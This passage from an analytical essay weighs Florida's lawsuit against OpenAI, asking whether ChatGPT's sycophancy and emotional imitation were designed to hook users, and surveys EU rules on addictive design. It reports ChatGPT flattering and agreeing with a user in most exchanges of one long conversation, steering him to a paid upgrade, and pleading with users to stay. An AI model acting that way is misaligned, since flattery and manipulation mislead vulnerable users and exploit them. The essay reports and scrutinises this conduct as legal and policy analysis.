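The third step is plausible for training data, since OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations by default. For subscriptions, Florida cites Allan Brooks, who upgraded after ChatGPT told him he would need the paid version to work out his theory. One upgrade can't show a pattern, and ChatGPT may have made the suggestion without OpenAI designing it to. OpenAI could settle the point from its own records by comparing how often people upgrade after long emotional conversations and after other conversations of the same length.

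The argument is weakest at the fourth step. In the same passage, the Florida Attorney General explains that ChatGPT imitates emotion "because it predicts that is how a human would respond". That describes emergent behavior, which could arise even if nobody at OpenAI had thought about subscriptions. The next paragraph begins "This is purposeful", but the evidence it gives is that ChatGPT's replies prolong conversations and that OpenAI benefits. Both would also be true if the behavior had emerged from training and OpenAI had merely welcomed it.

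ChatGPT's human-like manner meets only some of the criteria on the checklist for diagnostic features. OpenAI had an alternative, because researchers have shown that they can make a model colder. It also knew at least some of the effects, since its own staff helped study them. But Florida doesn't show that OpenAI gave anything up for the human-like manner, and user demand would also explain it.

Florida's claim about flattery has a similar gap. The state alleges that sycophancy was a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations", and cites a Washington Post analysis in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio means little without knowing what people asked. Someone who asks whether oil can replace butter in a cake should usually get a yes. Florida also cites Adler's more striking analysis of the Brooks transcripts, which found that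 ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. This shows how badly ChatGPT behaved in one long conversation but not who chose the behavior, and no inside account of GPT-4o describes anyone at OpenAI asking for flattery.

Another part of the complaint relies less on interpreting the product. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's 2024 launch up to the day before a Google release and cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Sam Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* that the state's attorney general also accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Emails, calendars and witnesses can confirm or refute these allegations. They would also show who made the decision, which matters because Florida has sued Altman personally and alleges that he chooses which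 features go ahead.

If Florida proves those allegations, they will support a claim of gross negligence far better than ChatGPT's use of "I" does. But a company that rushed a launch to beat Google was optimizing for speed, which doesn't explain why a chatbot would flatter people. To explain the flattery, Florida would do better to ask OpenAI for the trial results that led it to choose the April 2025 update, and for the later memo that set a target for daily users.

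Florida could win its negligence or deception claims even if its account of OpenAI's motive is wrong, so a win on those claims wouldn't confirm that OpenAI built ChatGPT to keep people hooked.

### Addictive design in the European Union

European regulators can act against addictive design without proving a motive. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law through features such as endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations.

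The Commission faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. This is nearly the same as the neglected-risk version of the late-night card, in which nobody looked at the logs. In the Commission's preliminary view, it was enough that TikTok had the information and failed to assess the danger properly, so the Commission didn't need to show that TikTok wanted children to stay awake.

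TikTok rejected the findings. At the preliminary stage, a company can examine the Commission's file and reply before any final decision, so the findings amount roughly to a detailed accusation. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok could also offer binding commitments to change its design, which would end the case without a ruling on what the company intended, as happened in Meta's case.

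The EU's AI Act addresses purpose more directly. It bans AI systems that use certain manipulative techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behavior in ways that cause significant harm. The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator doesn't have to prove the developer wanted the distortion. But the ban covers techniques that are subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative", so a company could still argue that its model's pleas for users to stay emerged without anyone intending them. That defense would be much weaker if the company had scripted a guilt message.
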